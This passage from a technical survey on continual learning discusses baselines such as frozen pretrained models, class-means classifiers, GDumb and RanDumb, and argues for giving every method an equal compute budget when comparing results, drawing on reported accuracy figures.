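| Untouched pretrained model | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 73.4 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, sequential fine-tuning beats every method designed to prevent forgetting, even though they tuned those methods' own settings and did not tune sequential fine-tuning. If sequential fine-tuning is the zero point, EWC's normalised score on the spatial tasks is −3.3, a useless description of a method that gained nine points over the untouched model. With the untouched model as the zero point instead, EWC scores 0.32 and sequential fine-tuning scores 0.84.

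Comparing against the untouched model also shows when training has done harm. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, the success rate on the spatial tasks fell from 56.9% before training to 29.9% at the end. Without the starting score, the final one could be mistaken for modest learning.

A frozen pretrained model with class means takes almost as little compute. It stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns each test example to the class with the nearest average. In Momeni and Liu's experiments, this baseline beat VAG on all four collections by 7 to 16 points. If a method fine-tunes a pretrained model and scores below this baseline, keeping the features frozen would have worked better.

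Class means can also help locate forgetting in a sequentially trained model. Kim and colleagues trained language models with LoRA on the Banking collection and measured a backward transfer of −86.1 points with the ordinary output layer. When they classified the same model's features by class means, backward transfer was −3.9 points. This fits their results from retraining the final layer, described in the first section.

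The pretrained model in a frozen baseline may already have learned the test classes from labelled examples. Momeni and Liu used image models pretrained without labels to reduce this problem. A frozen model can also do badly on images unlike any in its pretraining data, so its success on one benchmark doesn't show that learning new features is unnecessary in general.

### GDumb and its successors

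Plain experience replay is the obvious baseline for any method with a buffer. In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania proposed an even simpler one. GDumb fills a class-balanced buffer during the sequence without training a network. When someone wants a prediction, it trains one from scratch on the buffer alone.

If a method with the same buffer can't beat GDumb, it has gained nothing from the examples it trained on but didn't store. Many methods failed this test. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images and one pass over the data, GDumb scored 45.8%, while the best of ten other methods scored 35.5%. With 1,000 images in another comparison, GDumb scored 61.3% and the best competitor 49.3%.

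GDumb did much worse against competitors that could make many passes over each task. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, its final accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC. Those methods learned a lot from images they later discarded. But in a version that began with 50 classes and then added one class at a time, GDumb's average accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 44.2% for iCaRL and 47.1% for BiC. The same baseline can be weak or strong on one dataset, depending on how the experimenter divides the classes into tasks.

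Four years later, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues removed the buffer as well. Their baseline, RanDumb, uses nearly the same steps as KLDA but applies them to raw pixels instead of pretrained features. It sees each image once, stores none and learns no features. With one class per task, it scored 98.3% on MNIST, the same as one-pass joint training, and 28.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5% for the best earlier method and 33.0% for joint training. On CIFAR-10 it scored 55.6%, 3.3 points below that earlier method.

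This result is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about random features. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues argue that one pass with little or no storage gives a deep network too little chance to learn good features. Methods with more storage or heavier image augmentation sometimes matched or beat RanDumb. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, GDumb with 2,000 stored images scored 12.6%, compared with 11.6% for RanDumb.

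They also replaced the random features with those of a frozen pretrained model and compared the result with SLCA, which fine-tunes the same model slowly. The frozen version scored 64.9% against SLCA's 54.2% on ImageNet-R, and 67.1% against 18.2% on car photographs. However, they changed the benchmark to one new class per task and kept SLCA's original hyperparameters. The 18.2% is probably the result of unsuitable settings, so the gap on cars is a poor estimate of how much fine-tuning reduces accuracy.

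### Giving every row the same compute

Methods that use the same data may train for very different numbers of steps. Suppose a replay method makes ten passes over each task of CIFAR-100, with 32 new and 32 stored images per step. It takes 15,625 steps to cover the 50,000 training images ten times. Joint training for ten passes, with 64 images per batch, takes about 7,800 steps. It would need 20 passes to match the replay method in both steps and total images processed.

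Making the same number of passes over the data doesn't guarantee equal training time either. The *GDumb* paper lists training times for methods that read the data once: 105 seconds for sequential fine-tuning, 449 for A-GEM and 5,238 for GEM. GEM takes so long because it solves an optimisation problem to correct its gradients. The extra time could have been used for many more replay steps.

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) made compute the main constraint. They let every method store all past data but fixed the number of training steps at each stage. In one experiment, the model started with 1.2 million stored images and received 60,000 more at each of 20 stages. Each stage allowed 400 steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images, which was only 40% of the stored data by the fifth stage.

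Under these limits, none of the sampling strategies, distillation losses or output-layer corrections tested beat plain replay with uniform sampling, and the gap grew as the budget shrank. These results suggest that part of the more elaborate methods' published advantage depended on compute that the baseline could also have used. The experiments used a pretrained network and unlimited storage, so they don't show that those methods fail when storage is scarce.

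Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues counted steps rather than hours so that hardware and inefficient code wouldn't affect the comparison. But a step can take more compute in one method than in another. Distillation, for instance, runs a frozen copy of the model on every batch. If the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, the copy adds a third to the compute for each step, and an equal budget would allow only three quarters as many steps. Reporting steps, images processed and wall-clock time on the same hardware lets readers see such differences. Memory needs to be reported separately, as the section on buffer size explained.

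GDumb's accuracy also depends on the compute limit. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania measured 28.4% accuracy after 8 passes over the buffer, 43.9% after 128 and 47.5% after 512. The 128 passes process 64,000 images, not much more than one pass over the full training set of 50,000, so a single final training run takes little compute. But a system that must answer questions throughout the sequence would have to repeat that run after every update. The 2023 paper describes GDumb as "degenerate but well-performing" for this reason.

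Recent papers differ in how closely they match compute across methods. Zhu and colleagues gave joint training and replay 24,000 steps each, but sequential fine-tuning only 20,000. Another 4,000 steps would hardly have made up for its forgetting, since its backward transfer on the single-arm tasks was −81. Hu and colleagues closed the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training by doubling the training episodes on the weakest task. This shows that sequential training could match joint training, but not that it could do so with the same compute.

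Joint training can serve two purposes in a results table, and each needs a different budget. To estimate the highest accuracy the model can reach on the data, the experimenter should train until validation accuracy stops improving, even if this takes longer than the continual methods. To find out whether continual learning is worth using instead of retraining, the experimenter should give both the same total compute. If the model must be ready after each of ten equal tasks, retraining from scratch on all the data so far can then make only about 18% as many passes each time. A continual method may easily outperform the retrained model under this limit, even if it stays well below the fully trained joint model.
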